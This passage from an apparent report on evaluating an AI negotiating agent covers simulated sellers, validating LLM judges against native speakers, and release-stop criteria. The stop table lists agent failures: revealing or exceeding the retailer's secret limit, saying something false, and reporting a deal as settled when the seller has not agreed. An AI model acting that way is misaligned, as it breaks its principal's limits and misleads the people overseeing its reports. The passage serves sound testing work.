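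Testers who instead look for a model whose answers to value surveys resemble those of the seller's country would be relying on unstable measurements. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten survey questions to 12 models. In 42% of the usable cases, the variation from random sampling and rewording was larger than the differences between models. Making the prompt friendlier or more combative moved one model by 2.4 units on a map of national values, comparable to the distance between countries. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found similar instability and showed that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues didn't carry over to others.

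Testers who use a model to play the seller would do better to specify what the seller does, such as refusing with "we will look into it", than to name its country. They should try more than one model in the role and compare each model's behavior with human data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a check of this kind, in which researchers compared the offers and acceptance rates of simulated members of small-scale societies with those recorded by ethnographers. Until a simulated seller has passed such a check, testers can use it to find the agent's mistakes but not to estimate how often the agent will make them with people.

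### Checking a model that acts as judge

Hundreds of negotiations produce more letters than a few reviewers can read, so testers often use another language model to score them. These model judges can miss the problems the test is meant to find. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh helped identify cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 AI-written texts. The best model judge found 55% of the errors, and only 46% of the passages it flagged contained an error. Judges often overlooked problems of tone, association and missing context. One text, for example, described jasmine as a pleasant city smell, though many Indonesians associate it with funerals.

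Testers can't correct a model judge's scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, because judges score higher than people in some tests and lower in others. In *DIWALI* (2025), model judges rated texts adapted for Indian readers as more culturally relevant than human raters did, perhaps because the models gave too much credit for changed names. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which covered ten African languages, native speakers mostly gave higher scores than the judge. A judge can also rank two systems in the wrong order, as one did for the quality of their Bashkir in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026).

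An LLM used to judge the agent needs a separate check in each language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 studies and found that eight hadn't compared their judge with any human or reference answers. Some others had made this comparison only in English, where it was least needed.

For the bowls, two native speakers could each label the same 200 messages as a refusal, an acceptance or still open, without seeing the judge's labels. At least 50 of the messages should be indirect refusals. The testers first check how often the two speakers agree, because a judge can't be expected to match speakers who disagree with each other. They then compare the judge's labels with the speakers' labels on the messages where both speakers agree.

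A judge that misses every indirect refusal can still agree with the raters on most messages. If 10 of 100 messages are indirect refusals and the judge labels only the other 90 correctly, agreement is 90%. The testers should therefore report separately what share of the indirect refusals the judge finds. If it finds 40 out of 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%, so it might miss as many as a third of indirect refusals in general.

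Having people review models' verdicts can help testers choose which model to use as a judge. When Liu and colleagues had people review two models' verdicts on whether someone had followed a cultural norm, the reviewers accepted 92% of one model's verdicts and 73% of the other's. Simple rules can also help. In *LoCar* (2026), a model judging Korean speech levels agreed with people 50% of the time at the most formal level, and 93% of the time after the researchers added a rule that checked word endings. A rule can also check whether a letter contains the retailer's secret limit.

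A politeness score cannot replace these checks, because it measures wording, not whether the two sides understood each other. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a model judge identified the type of politeness correctly in 91% of clear cases, but in another collection of remarks it recognised only 1 of 14 indirect criticisms. The human labellers, unlike the judge, knew how the speaker had privately rated the performance, and they counted "It was interesting" as criticism if the rating was 0 out of 3. Polite replies to taarof can also be inappropriate. If the pottery's owner had just refused in vague terms, "Thank you so much for confirming!" would score well for politeness but be a serious mistake.

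### When to stop

The testers should decide what would stop the release before they see any results:

| Stage | Result that should stop release |
| --- | --- |
| Simulated sellers | The agent reveals a secret limit, exceeds it or says something false in any run |
| Bilingual reviewers | Both reviewers find that the agent recorded the same refusal as an acceptance |
| Paid human counterparts | The agent's deals lead to more disputed commitments than those of human buyers in the same scenarios |
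| Limited use with approval | The agent drafts a message or report that treats a deal as settled when the seller has not agreed |

An agent that passes the first stage may still be unsafe. If it made no such mistake in 405 runs, but those runs provided only as much information as 150 independent ones, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 2%.

The bilingual reviewers should read the original letters without knowing which condition each came from. They can also judge whether the letters sound natural. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026), Estonian reviewers found AI-written dialogues logical but too formal, with phrases that seemed translated from English. A pottery owner might mistake that formality for coldness. Unnatural wording alone needn't stop the release, but the testers should fix it before paying people to bargain with the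 agent.

The human counterparts should come from the seller's culture and ideally sell things for a living. Unlike the participants who faced GPT-4 in the jersey disputes, they should know they are dealing with AI, because the agent will have to disclose this when it is used. Some should bargain with a human buyer instead, to provide the comparison in the table. Without this comparison, testers couldn't tell whether the agent caused a misunderstanding or such misunderstandings are common in any negotiation of this kind.

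Hiring 300 participants at the rates paid for the jersey disputes would cost at most $1,950 before fees, though experienced sellers would probably want more. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes a method that combines human results with model predictions, which can make estimates more precise without treating the predictions as human data. This could help testers who can afford only a small group of sellers.

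In the last stage, the approver must be able to read the owner's language. Someone who sees only the agent's translation would approve "the pottery has accepted" without knowing that the owner wrote "we will look into it". Approvers may also stop reading carefully after many good drafts, so the testers could occasionally include a faulty one to see whether they catch it. Even after 20 real orders without a mistake, the failure rate could still be about one in seven, so a person should keep approving any order whose loss would seriously harm the retailer.
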